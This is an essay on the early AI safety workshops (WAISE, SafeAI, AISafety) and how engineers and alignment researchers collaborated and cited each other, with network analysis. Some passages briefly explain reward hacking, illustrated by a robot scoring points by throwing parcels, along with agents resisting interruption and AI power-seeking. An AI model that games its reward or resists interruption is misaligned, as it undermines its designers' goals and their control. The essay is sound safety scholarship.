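# Which research directions from the early AI safety workshops were continued and which were abandoned

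## The workshops of 2018 to 2020 and the two communities they brought together

AI safety is research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence. Two communities with different training and concerns work on it. In the dependable-systems community, engineers and researchers study the safety and reliability of critical systems such as aircraft, cars and medical devices. AI became relevant to their work when manufacturers began building learning software into those machines. The alignment community studies how to make AI systems, especially highly capable ones, pursue what people intend.

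From September 2018 to February 2020, members of both communities published in the same three workshop series, WAISE, SafeAI and AISafety. In computer science, a workshop is a meeting of a day or two held alongside a larger conference, with its own call for papers and often its own proceedings. The five workshops held in this period published 97 papers. Some belong to lines of work that researchers still pursue in 2026, and others had no successor.

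### Three workshops and 97 papers

The Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) came first. Huáscar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST organised it with Orlando Avila-García of the IT company Atos, Rob Alexander of the University of York and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath. They held it at SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference that dates from 1979, so the alignment researchers were guests at an engineers' conference. The steering committee had members from both communities, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Roman Yampolskiy of Louisville, who both write about the risks of advanced AI, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon, an engineer known for his work on self-driving cars.

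In *WAISE 2018*, Faria (2018) forwarded the call for papers to a mailing list of safety engineers. The call described approaches to AI safety as ranging from pure moral philosophy to pure engineering, and invited people to combine them. The organisers listed 29 topics, including certification, runtime monitoring and "the values alignment problem". The list also included all five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that did much to set the alignment community's early agenda: side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration and distributional shift.

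Four months later Espinoza took the idea to AAAI, a general AI conference, under the name SafeAI. His co-organisers were Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, José Hernández-Orallo of Valencia and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival, helped to run it. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) gives the motive as embedding safety in the wider field and offering a place to publish. The 2019 SafeAI call kept many of the engineering topics and added some that WAISE had not listed, including the interruptibility of AI systems and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

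AISafety followed in August 2019 at IJCAI, another general AI conference, with a larger committee that now included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Its organisers were more critical of traditional safety engineering, and in their call they described its assumptions as inadequate for learning systems that act in the physical world with growing autonomy. They also asked authors to connect the problems of present-day AI with those of future AGI, and they devoted the second day to an attempt at a shared map of the field. John McDermid of York, a senior figure in safety engineering, joined the organisers of SafeAI 2020, which kept the previous year's list of topics.

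| Edition | Host conference | Place and date | Papers printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAISE 2018 | SAFECOMP | Västerås, 18 September 2018 | 17 |
| SafeAI 2019 | AAAI | Honolulu, 27 January 2019 | 22 |
| AISafety 2019 | IJCAI | Macao, 11–12 August 2019 | 21 |
| WAISE 2019 | SAFECOMP | Turku, 10 September 2019 | 13 |
| SafeAI 2020 | AAAI | New York, 7 February 2020 | 24 |

These counts include posters and invited speakers' papers. The WAISE counts come from SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018) and the workshop volume *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security*, edited by Romanovsky, Troubitsyna and colleagues (2019). The public index dblp lists the papers from the other workshops under *SafeAI@AAAI 2019*, *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* and *SafeAI@AAAI 2020*. SafeAI 2020 met in February, but submissions closed on 20 November 2019, so its papers are work from 2019.

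The calls for papers were more balanced between the two communities than the accepted papers were. At WAISE 2018, two of the six sessions dealt with automated driving, and only a handful of papers touched on human values or AGI. A year later, none of WAISE's 13 papers addressed side effects, reward hacking or interruptibility. Alignment researchers sent that work to the AI conferences instead. AISafety 2019 had a session of four papers on the safety of reinforcement learning, followed by a session on autonomous vehicles. The two communities shared a programme more often at AAAI and IJCAI than at the engineers' own venues.

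The workshops deliberately set a low bar for acceptance. In 2018, SAFECOMP's main conference accepted 20 of 63 submissions, while its five workshops together accepted 49 of 73. The workshop chair explained that authors were welcome to send work in progress and potentially controversial ideas. Many workshop papers are tentative, so the lack of a follow-up to a paper is not in itself a mark against it.

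### Neural networks, reinforcement learning and reward

Most of the papers concern machine learning, in which a computer works out the rule for a task from data instead of a programmer writing it. The rule usually takes the form of a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in successive layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function to produce values called activations. Training means repeatedly showing the network examples and adjusting its weights slightly to bring its output closer to the right answer. The trained network may tell a pedestrian from a lamp post very reliably, but nobody wrote down how it does so, and an engineer cannot check the rule line by line.

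Reinforcement learning trains a system, the agent, through the results of its own actions. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's way of choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Usually later rewards count for a little less, so that the quantity to maximise is

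$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The policy is often a neural network, in which case the method has the name deep reinforcement learning.

The problem starts with the reward, because designers choose the rule that computes it and that rule is a stand-in for what they want. For example, a warehouse robot might receive one point for every parcel that crosses a line on the floor. If throwing parcels is faster than carrying them, training will favour throwing, and the robot will score highly without any malfunction. Researchers call this reward hacking or reward gaming. A negative reward for broken parcels would fix this case, but only if the designers had anticipated the problem.

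### Two ideas of safety

Safety engineers start from the hazard. Bragg, who worked for the missile maker MBDA, and Habli, at York, give the standard vocabulary in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (2018), a paper for the first WAISE. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and an accident is the harm that follows when nobody has controlled the hazard well enough. In their example of a canister of high-pressure gas, the gas is the hazard and a violent rupture is the accident. Strong steel and a relief valve lower the risk of rupture, but never to zero. Engineers therefore claim only that a system is "acceptably safe", and they have to say to whom it is acceptable, and where. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the car industry commonly defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, a definition that goes back to the standard ISO 26262.

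Engineers make the case that a system is safe for a defined operating environment, such as particular roads, weather and speeds. They predict how the system will behave in that environment, look for ways it could fail, and set constraints to prevent those failures. If the predictions stop holding, the safety argument is no longer convincing and someone has to revisit it. Bragg and Habli saw that reinforcement learning makes this procedure much harder to apply, because a system that keeps learning may change how it makes decisions. They also saw that an agent under tight restrictions may never discover the safest action, so too many safety constraints could make the whole system less safe. They added that a wrong output is not necessarily dangerous, and that engineers can tolerate errors that do not lead to harm.

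Alignment researchers worry that the goal people write down will differ from the one they have, and that a capable system will pursue the written one. ICLR, a conference for neural-network research, hosted a workshop on safe machine learning in 2019. According to ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, current algorithms often optimise for objectives that are "misaligned with human preferences", and the problem is likely to get worse as more advanced systems find cleverer ways to satisfy a bad objective. To study such failures, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a set of small test environments at the company DeepMind. Each isolates one problem, such as side effects, reward gaming, or whether people can interrupt an agent safely.

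Safety engineers can make a gas canister safer by using better steel, but on the alignment view, better optimisation can make a badly specified system more dangerous, because the system gets better at meeting a faulty specification. Engineers can also limit the conditions in which a system is used, for example by refusing to certify a car for snow. Alignment researchers who worry about systems much more capable than today's cannot set such a limit, and they often have no existing system to inspect.

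The contrast between the two communities was not absolute. Bragg and Habli attribute the idea that accidents come from identifiable failures of single components to an older approach to safety, and they describe a newer one that looks at a system's ability to adapt. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI the lessons of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has long held that accidents can happen when every part works as specified, which is close to the alignment concern. Bragg and Habli also responded to Russell's proposal that a robot should aim only to realise human values, start out uncertain what these are, and learn about them from human behaviour. They asked whose values these would be, since people differ over how to trade safety against privacy or liberty, and a safety argument has to name the people who bear the risk. Some researchers already recognised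 the gap between the communities at the time. Nascimento and colleagues (2018) presented *Concerns on the Differences Between AI and System Safety Mindsets Impacting Autonomous Vehicles Safety* at the same workshop.

### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

If AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the alignment community and safety engineers were already in the same field, and the workshops that brought them together were overdue. Otherwise, some distance between the two communities was reasonable. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that AI safety is not a branch of safety engineering, though they acknowledge the strengths of the opposing view.

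The argument for treating AI safety as safety engineering applied to AI is that much of it already looks like engineering. Work on robustness and on detecting abnormal inputs estimates and improves the reliability of components. Studies of faulty rewards can be seen as hazard identification, in which an engineer lists the ways a system could cause harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept all this, but add that the thesis has content only in a strong form, in which safety engineering has its own methods and work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies those methods to AI. Without the second half, the thesis amounts to the truism that both fields try to prevent harm.

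They answer no because the strong form leaves out too much, including arguments about whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, philosophical work on what alignment means, and proposals to license large models. They argue that a definition of a field should explain why its central projects belong together and should help to reduce harm. Restricting the field to engineering does neither, they say, since funders and policymakers would then overlook useful work because it used other methods. They also hold that autonomous, agentic AI has no analogue in traditional safety engineering. They define AI safety research more broadly, as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

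The argument succeeds against the strong thesis, but not many people hold that thesis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that some people who link the fields claim only that lessons from safety engineering apply to AI, and nothing in their paper counts against that claim. The remark about agentic AI also seems too hasty. Bragg and Habli took a learning agent, asked what its hazards were and sketched an argument for its safety, which is at least the beginning of an analogue. Some of the workshop papers proposed methods that engineers could use directly, such as penalties for side effects or detectors for tampered networks. SafeAI also published an attempt to ground human values in neuroscience, which engineers could use only after a great deal of further work, if at all.

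### What counts as continued, and what is a good reason to stop

A research direction is a series of papers that share a problem and a method and can be traced through their authors or citations. It has continued if later papers develop the same method for the same problem. Citations alone do not show this, since a paper can be cited hundreds of times as background without anyone developing its method. A direction has moved if the work goes on in another community or on another kind of system, as when a technique for game-playing agents is later used in research on chatbots. It counts as abandoned if the original authors stopped and no one else developed the method, and as revived if someone took it up again after a gap of several years. These labels describe the record up to 2026, and someone may still take up an abandoned direction.

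A good reason to abandon a research direction would still persuade a new researcher with money, time and no attachment to the old work. A negative result can be such a reason. If someone shows that a detector misses any attack designed with it in mind, there is little point in refining the detector. A better method can also be a good reason, as long as it addresses the same problem and not an easier related one. The disappearance of the systems a method was meant for is a good reason too, but it needs the most care, because the same problem can occur in newer systems. In reinforcement learning, for example, most of the effort no longer goes into small agents in grid-like worlds, but developers use reinforcement learning from human preferences to fine-tune language models, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, so a flaw in how rewards work may now occur there instead.

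Many research directions disappeared from the literature because fashions changed, an author left or a grant ended. These may be sensible reasons for a researcher to move on, but they are weak reasons to abandon a direction because they have no bearing on whether the method worked. Researchers seldom publish their reasons for stopping, and failed experiments often go unpublished, so one usually has to infer the reason from later work, such as a published refutation or a rival method that took over the same benchmark. Where no such evidence exists, the reason is unknown.

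## Who wrote with whom and who cited whom

Joint papers and citations are better evidence than shared proceedings of whether the workshops of 2018 to 2020 brought engineers and alignment researchers together, because two papers can appear in the same volume even if their authors have never met. Joint papers show who worked together, and reference lists show whose work an author had read, or at least looked up.

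### How a co-authorship network works

In a co-authorship network, each point is an author, and a link joins two authors who have written a paper together. The simplest version counts all links equally, which gives long author lists too much influence, because a paper with $n$ authors creates $n(n-1)/2$ links. In the first WAISE volume, whose contents are listed in dblp's *37th SAFECOMP Workshops 2018*, 17 papers create 94 different links, and 36 of these come from one paper by Nascimento and eight colleagues on the differences between the AI and system safety mindsets.

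Mark Newman, a physicist who studies networks, dealt with this by giving each link the weight $1/(n-1)$. If two people have written several papers together, the weights add up:

$$w_{ij} = \sum_{p} \frac{1}{n_p - 1}$$

The sum runs over the papers $p$ that authors $i$ and $j$ wrote together, where paper $p$ has $n_p$ authors. The assumption is that somebody who writes with one colleague works more closely with that colleague than somebody who writes with eight does with each of them.

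Bragg and Habli have two joint papers in the 2018 volume. They wrote the one on reinforcement learning by themselves, so it adds $1/(2-1) = 1$ to their link. They wrote the other, on moral responsibility for autonomous systems, with Zoë Porter and Helen Monkhouse. It has four authors and adds $1/3$ to each of the six links between them. Habli's links in that volume are therefore

$$w_{\text{Bragg}} = 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}, \qquad w_{\text{Porter}} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad w_{\text{Monkhouse}} = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

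and they sum to 2, which is the number of papers he wrote. This holds for anyone who never wrote alone, since under Newman's rule each joint paper adds exactly 1 to an author's total. The paper by Nascimento and colleagues makes up 38% of the links in the volume but only 15% of the total weight.

Some analysts use $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ instead, which discounts papers with many authors less. The link between Bragg and Habli then has a weight of 1.58, and Habli's total rises to 2.73, because the four-author paper now adds $\sqrt{3}$ to it. The choice matters little for papers by two or three people but a lot for documents with dozens of authors.

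Once each author has a community label, analysts can calculate the network's homophily, the share of links that join two members of the same community. A high value doesn't by itself show a divide. If 90 of 100 authors are engineers and everyone picks co-authors at random, about 82% of the links will join people from the same community. Analysts therefore compare the observed value with that of a null model, a version of the network with randomly assigned labels or links.

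Co-authorship misses much of the contact between researchers. Two people may review each other's papers, argue at every workshop and change each other's minds without writing anything together. Citations capture some of this contact, but an author may also cite a paper out of courtesy or to attack it. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) chose co-authorship for a large study of the two communities because they considered it the most direct sign of collaboration and found citations too noisy. They acknowledge that their method measures social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still have spread between people who never worked together.

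### The authors who came back

The second WAISE volume, which dblp lists in *38th SAFECOMP Workshops 2019*, completes the set of five. The five volumes name 273 different authors, of whom 241 appear in only one edition and 32 appear in more than one.

Here, an author counts as part of the dependable-systems community if at least one of their workshop papers deals with the assurance, testing, monitoring or certification of safety-critical products or of learned components for them, and none deals with alignment. An author counts as part of the alignment community if at least one of their workshop papers deals with the goals or values of AI systems, human control over them, or AGI, and none deals with the dependable-systems subjects. Judged by the titles of their papers, the 32 authors divide as follows.

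| Label | Authors, with the number of editions in which they appear |
|---|---|
| Dependable systems (20) | Habli (4); Czarnecki, Knoll, Osman, Salay, Shafaei (3 each); Ashmore, Camargo, Cugnasca, de Almeida, Fratrik, Hawkins, Henne, Kläs, Koopman, Kugele, Nascimento, Schwaiger, Vismari, Weiss (2 each) |
| Alignment (8) | Behzadan (5); Eckersley, Hay, Hernández-Orallo, Munir, Safron, Sarma, Yampolskiy (2 each) |
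| Neither (4) | Virginia Dignum, Hsu, Precup, Rahwan (2 each) |

Some of these labels are debatable. Vahid Behzadan is the most frequent author, with seven papers, and the only one with a paper in all five editions. Under the rule, he belongs to the alignment community because of two papers he wrote with Yampolskiy and Arslan Munir, one on psychopathology as a model for failures of AI and AGI, the other on addictive behaviour in reinforcement learning agents. Most of his other papers are about attacks on reinforcement learning, so one could just as well call him a security researcher. Dignum wrote about explaining and verifying the values of AI systems, which is close to alignment, but she works in machine ethics. Moving Behzadan to the last row, or Dignum to the alignment row, would not create a link between the two communities. Such links, to Munir and Yampolskiy, would appear only if Behzadan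 were counted as an engineer.

All 28 links between people in the first two rows join people with the same label. The homophily is therefore 100%, compared with an average of about 58% if the 20 and 8 labels were distributed at random. Most of this result follows from the labelling rule. A paper's topic helps decide the label of each co-author, so co-authors usually end up in the same row. For the 233 people with a single paper, that paper alone decides the label, so any two of them who share a paper must have the same label.

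The shape of the network is more informative because it doesn't depend on the labels. No chain of joint papers, through any number of intermediate authors, connects any of the 20 engineers to any of the eight alignment authors. The engineers belong to eight separate groups with 56 members in total, and the alignment authors belong to four groups with 15 members in total. The largest connected group in all five volumes, the one around Habli, has only 13 people.

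The workshops appear to have produced no joint research between the communities. But teams normally presented their own work, and the eight engineering groups didn't write with one another there either, so this isn't evidence of an unusual divide. Krzysztof Czarnecki's group and Alois Knoll's group, for example, both worked on uncertainty in automated driving and each attended three of the five editions, but they published no joint paper there.

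The workshop volumes also miss links that existed elsewhere. In them, Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has two co-authors, Matthew Hill and Alec Banks, and no connection to Habli's group. But in 2019 he published *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of ways to gather evidence that a learned component is safe, with the York researchers Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson, who both belong to Habli's group in the workshop network. This paper connects the two groups, which appear separate that year in the workshop volumes.

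### Committees and very long author lists

Members of the two communities did serve together on committees. The call for WAISE 2018 that Faria forwarded lists six people on the steering committee: Russell, Yampolskiy, Koopman, Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Raja Chatila of the Sorbonne's robotics institute, and Nozha Boujemaa of the French research institute INRIA. Of the six, only Koopman and Yampolskiy published at any of the five workshops. Both had papers at SafeAI 2019, in different sessions and with different co-authors.

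dblp lists eight editors for the SafeAI 2020 proceedings, among them McDermid and Espinoza as well as Hernández-Orallo, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mallah. If co-editing counted as joint publication, this volume would connect the two sides of the network. McDermid gave the invited paper at AISafety 2019 with Yan Jia and Habli, which puts him in the York group. Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote a paper on the safety-relevant characteristics of AI systems for SafeAI 2019.

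Committee work is collaboration, since organisers have to agree on a list of topics, find reviewers and decide what to accept. The SafeAI committee included people who could judge both engineering and alignment papers, and it could accept both kinds without resolving the scientific differences between them. An engineer and an alignment researcher who write a paper together have to agree on one problem and on what would count as evidence. The organisers needed an agreed view only for the shared map of the field.

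People on opposite sides of the divide did write together outside the workshops, mostly in documents with very long author lists. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, has 59 authors, including Eckersley, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who specialises in safety-critical systems. OpenAI's 2021 paper on language models that write code lists Khlaaf, Amodei and Jan Leike among its authors. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 lists 96 authors, including McDermid and Russell.

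In an unweighted network, the 2025 report would link McDermid to Russell as strongly as their two workshop papers link Bragg to Habli. Newman's rule gives the link between McDermid and Russell a weight of 1/95, or about 0.01, while the square-root rule gives it 0.10. Neither figure can be called correct, because an author list that long doesn't show whether two people on it ever exchanged a draft. The lower weight seems more cautious, but it may undervalue such documents, where governments and companies are likely to encounter ideas from both communities.

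### What the reference lists contain

Citations are a better test of whether the communities learned from each other, provided one checks what each citation is for. Two agenda papers represent the alignment side well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out the five problems that the first WAISE call later adopted, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) gave a revised and longer list. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers.

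The survey by Ashmore and colleagues covers the whole life of a learned component, from data collection to operation. In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) sorted newer techniques by the project stage at which engineers could use them. Christian Ellis and Lance Fiondella work at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, and Maggie Wigness works at the US Army Research Laboratory.

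| Paper | Side | Cited from the other side | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Alignment | Verification of aircraft collision avoidance and traffic control | Example of a neighbouring field |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Alignment | Leveson's system safety, a 1984 report on aircraft, failure mode analysis | Reasons to start early, and the limits of older methods |
| Ashmore and colleagues, 2019 | Dependable systems | No alignment research | None |
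| Ellis and colleagues, 2023 | Dependable systems | *Concrete Problems*, a second alignment agenda, work on generality and control | Failure modes to consider during development |

Amodei and colleagues discuss the engineers' work in one paragraph near the end of their paper. They call the formal verification of the American aircraft collision avoidance system (proving mathematically that it has certain properties) "impressive and successful". They add that these engineers had not yet focused much on modern machine learning, where such proofs are often infeasible. That was a fair description in 2016. They also borrow reachability analysis from control engineering, which works out whether a system can always get back to a safe region by following a known, cautious policy. They suggest using it to limit side effects and to decide what a system should do when it meets unfamiliar inputs.

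Amodei and colleagues cite no work on hazard analysis or safety cases, however, and they use some of the engineers' vocabulary differently. They define accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, whereas safety engineers use the word for the harm that follows. The same behaviour may cause an accident in the engineers' sense on a motorway but not on an empty test track.

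By 2021 the alignment side had read more safety engineering. Hendrycks and colleagues cite F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller, who reported in 1984 that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. They take this as a reason to begin safety research before dangerous systems exist. They also cite studies of high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews and nuclear plant operators, which avoid disasters unusually well despite hazardous work. They think such organisations may one day run powerful AI systems and will need detectors that warn of anomalies without so many false alarms that operators ignore them.

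Hendrycks and colleagues are more sceptical about the engineers' methods. Failure mode and effect analysis, in which engineers ask how each part of a machine could fail, came from electromechanical hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues say that safety methods for hardware did not generalise to software, and they expect that those for software will not generalise to machine learning. Their reasons are that nobody writes the rules a neural network follows, the network has no separate modules in which to locate an error, and a short patch can't make it error-free. These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't show that the methods can't be adapted, and by then engineers had spent several years trying to adapt them.

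None of that newer work is among the paper's 210 references. Hendrycks and colleagues took lessons about aircraft and power stations from safety engineers, but did not cite what safety engineers were then writing about neural networks. Ashmore and colleagues had reached a similar view on one point two years earlier, remarking in their survey that updating a model with data from operation "has no clear software engineering counterpart" and that methods for doing it safely are scarce. Of the 97 workshop papers, Hendrycks and colleagues cite only SafeLife, a test environment for side effects that Carroll Wainwright and Eckersley presented at SafeAI 2020, and which came from their own field rather than from safety engineering.

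In the other direction, none of the 184 references in the survey by Ashmore and colleagues is to *Concrete Problems* or any other work on alignment. The closest are a standard textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig and a general survey of safe reinforcement learning by Javier García and Fernando Fernández. The omission is odd because the subjects overlap. Ashmore and colleagues list the timely detection of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, as an open challenge, and distributional shift is also the fifth of the concrete problems. For detection methods, they cite statistical work on shifting data sets and a paper that Ashmore and Hill gave at WAISE 2018, which is in the same volume as the alignment papers.

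The two groups did share sources in mainstream machine learning. Both *Concrete Problems* and the survey cite the review by García and Fernández and the early papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Citation researchers use the term bibliographic coupling when two papers cite the same third paper without citing each other. The shared citations suggest that each community followed the machine learning literature closely but took its ideas about safety from its own tradition.

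Some safety guidance has a good reason for leaving out alignment research. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build safety cases for learned components. Its recommended introductory reading covers autonomous systems, safety cases, assurance practice and machine learning, with no heading for alignment. The guidance concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it is used, because this was the main use of machine learning in autonomous systems. A component that draws boxes around pedestrians takes no actions of its own and receives no reward while it operates, so research on reward hacking or on agents that resist interruption has little to offer its developers.

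At least one idea from the alignment side of the workshops did reach engineers. Ellis and colleagues take up the argument, which John Burden and Hernández-Orallo had made at SafeAI 2020, that one can describe the scope of a system's safety problems by its generality, its capability and the degree of control over it. They treat AI safety as one group of techniques for the development stage, next to uncertainty estimation and formal methods, and describe the five problems of Amodei and colleagues as failure modes, which is an engineer's term.

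Ellis and colleagues object that AI safety researchers mostly study agents in artificial environments, which leaves a gap between the theory and physical robots. They doubt that the alignment community's methods will carry over to the physical world and don't think they are enough to assure a vehicle, although they expect systems built with them to perform better in tests. Hendrycks and colleagues had doubted that the engineers' methods would scale up to machine learning. Both doubts are reasonable, and a joint paper would be a good way to test either of them.

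The five documents suggest that the two sides took different things from each other. Alignment researchers cited safety engineers for history and general lessons about organisations, but neither of the alignment agendas cites a safety case for a learning system. When engineers cited alignment research at all, they wanted lists of failure modes and techniques. Five documents are too few to show how often the two sides cited each other in general, and there were also direct exchanges at the workshops, such as Bragg and Habli's response to Russell.

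The WAISE 2018 paper by Nascimento and colleagues is also relevant because it is about the gap in mindsets. Its title contrasts system safety with AI in general, and its application is autonomous vehicles, so the contrast is a little different from the one between engineers and alignment researchers. A developer of driving software who cares about accuracy on a test set may think as differently from Russell as from Koopman. All nine authors are in the same connected group of the workshop network, which includes none of the eight alignment authors. Five of the nine returned in 2019 with a paper on the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash.

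### Later network studies

In the largest study of a comparable divide, Roytburg and Miller examined how far AI safety and AI ethics have separated. They define safety as work on alignment, control, robustness and catastrophic risk, and ethics as work on fairness, accountability and present harms. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, filtered them with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the results with a language model. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

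A paper counts as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. Authors get their labels from their papers in the same way. The network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and its homophily is 83.1%. To test whether chance could explain this, Roytburg and Miller compared the network with two null models, one with the labels shuffled and the links unchanged, and one with the links randomised but each author's number of links unchanged. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either model.

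The result is less clear than it looks, for much the same reason as the 100% figure among the workshop regulars. By definition, a pure safety author's papers all match only safety keywords and a pure ethics author's papers all match only ethics keywords, so the two can never share a paper. Every path between the two groups therefore has to go through a mixed author. Shuffling labels among authors removes this restriction, so some of the difference between the null model and the real network must come from the method. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then work out the authors' labels again.

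Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 (51%) have worked on both subjects, going by the study's own keywords. That much overlap fits poorly with the description of the field as "deeply insular".

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure is 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration would exist whatever the authors worked on, as tends to happen in networks with a few very productive people. Roytburg and Miller's evidence on distance is somewhat better. Only 16.9% of safety-ethics author pairs are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The problem with the labels also affects this comparison, so it supports a moderate separation at most.

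In 2026, a group of doctoral students in the social sciences ran a smaller project. They chose 200 AI safety papers by hand, from landmark papers and expert reading lists, and built a network of their 1,815 authors with the square-root weights. More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected group. People with more than one affiliation, often because they had moved between universities and companies, make up less than a tenth of the authors but over 60% of those who most often lie on the shortest paths between others. In the workshops, the largest group had only 13 of 273 authors. This difference is little evidence of how readily researchers in each field collaborate, because papers that many people consider essential often have long author lists, and each list connects everyone on it. Readers of the project also objected that 200 papers was a narrow base.

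Neither project measures the divide between engineers and alignment researchers. Roytburg and Miller use only two labels, safety and ethics, so an engineer who published on robustness at AAAI would probably count as a safety researcher along with Russell. Their twelve conferences don't include SAFECOMP, and their data begin in 2020, when the period of the five workshops was ending. The students sorted authors by the kind of institution they worked for. They drew their papers from what alignment researchers regard as the canon, so the network includes engineers only if the alignment community had already noticed their work.

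A full study would have to cover the engineers' own conferences and journals, as well as the preprints and online forums where much alignment research appears. It would also need to label authors by community without relying on the papers in the network. One could base the labels on each author's training or pre-2018 publications and ask people from both communities to check doubtful cases. For citations, someone would have to read the passages and record whether the citing authors used a method, mentioned it or rejected it, because a count gives a citation of the 1984 aircraft report the same weight as a citation of a working detector.

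The hardest question to answer would be whether the workshops made a difference. This would require the complete publication records of the 273 authors for some years before and after they attended, and a comparison group of similar researchers who did not attend. McDermid and Russell, for example, might have ended up on the same report in 2025 even if WAISE had never existed.

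## The attempt to agree on one map of AI safety

The workshop organisers called their shared map of the field the AI Safety Landscape and began work on it on 12 August 2019, the second day of AISafety in Macao. In their call for papers, they planned short invited talks on each "dimension" of the field, followed by panels, and asked for two- to four-page position papers on the map. McDermid was due to speak on 12 August, according to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019 Workshop*. The printed proceedings have no session on the Landscape.

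The chairs gave their reasons in a set of slides, *AI Safety Landscape*. Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that AI safety was stretching the limits of traditional safety engineering, and that people needed to agree more on terms before they could see which theories and technical solutions existed and where the gaps were.

Engineers use the word "assurance" for all the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe. Researchers at DeepMind used it more narrowly, for monitoring and controlling systems in operation, as Francis Rhys Ward explained in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020). An engineer and an alignment researcher could therefore agree that assurance needed more funding but have different research in mind.

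### Three existing maps

The chairs named three existing maps and wanted to coordinate with the people behind them. The Future of Life Institute had a map of research topics, which Krakovna (2017) pointed to in slides on AI safety research. York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme had a Body of Knowledge, a reference work of practical guidance for developers and regulators. Ward's examples of its guidance include how to analyse the hazards of a robot that works beside people and use simulation as evidence for a self-driving car.

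DeepMind's map divided technical problems into three groups. Specification covers whether a system has the right goal, robustness covers how it copes with disturbances in its environment, and assurance has the narrow sense given above. Ward said that the groups overlap and that a real system would need solutions from all of them. The division had spread beyond DeepMind by the time Goodfellow, Shah and colleagues (2019) held a panel, *Research priorities in AI safety*, at an ICLR workshop whose title included all three terms.

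These maps were hard to combine because they served different purposes. A researcher might use the first to find a topic, and a developer might use the second to certify a robot, while DeepMind's scheme was mainly a way to sort problems. The eight chairs included Mallah, who worked for the Future of Life Institute, and McDermid, who directed the York programme, but nobody from DeepMind.

The chairs planned to start with a series of workshop reports that would summarise the discussions, list the subfields that people in AI safety ought to know, and outline the needs, challenges, practices and gaps. Later the reports might grow into a more formal body of knowledge. The chairs wanted to include only generally accepted knowledge that applied to most AI safety problems. That rule is sensible for a mature profession but was hard to meet in AI safety, because people in the field did not yet agree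 on its vocabulary.

### The meeting of February 2020

The second meeting took place at Bloomberg's offices on 6 February 2020, the day before SafeAI opened in New York. The participants tried to agree on the final product and moved towards an online, interactive knowledge base, with a working group to run it, moderators, and incentives to contribute. They expected researchers, engineers in industry, regulators, journalists and lay readers to use it. Each group would have its own entry point, and the tool would rearrange its contents to suit the user's situation. It would also translate between different communities' terminologies. They had not decided whether it should be a wiki.

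The participants had more trouble with the categories. They were still asking whether to build on existing taxonomies or start from scratch, and they had many objections to the draft list, which left out policy and governance. Some thought ethics might need its own category, and others wondered whether to split the foundations category into theory and risk assessment. They also asked whether system architecture should include runtime monitoring, in which a second component watches a system while it operates. DeepMind's scheme lists this technique under assurance. The chairs promised a second version with a list of what each category covered.

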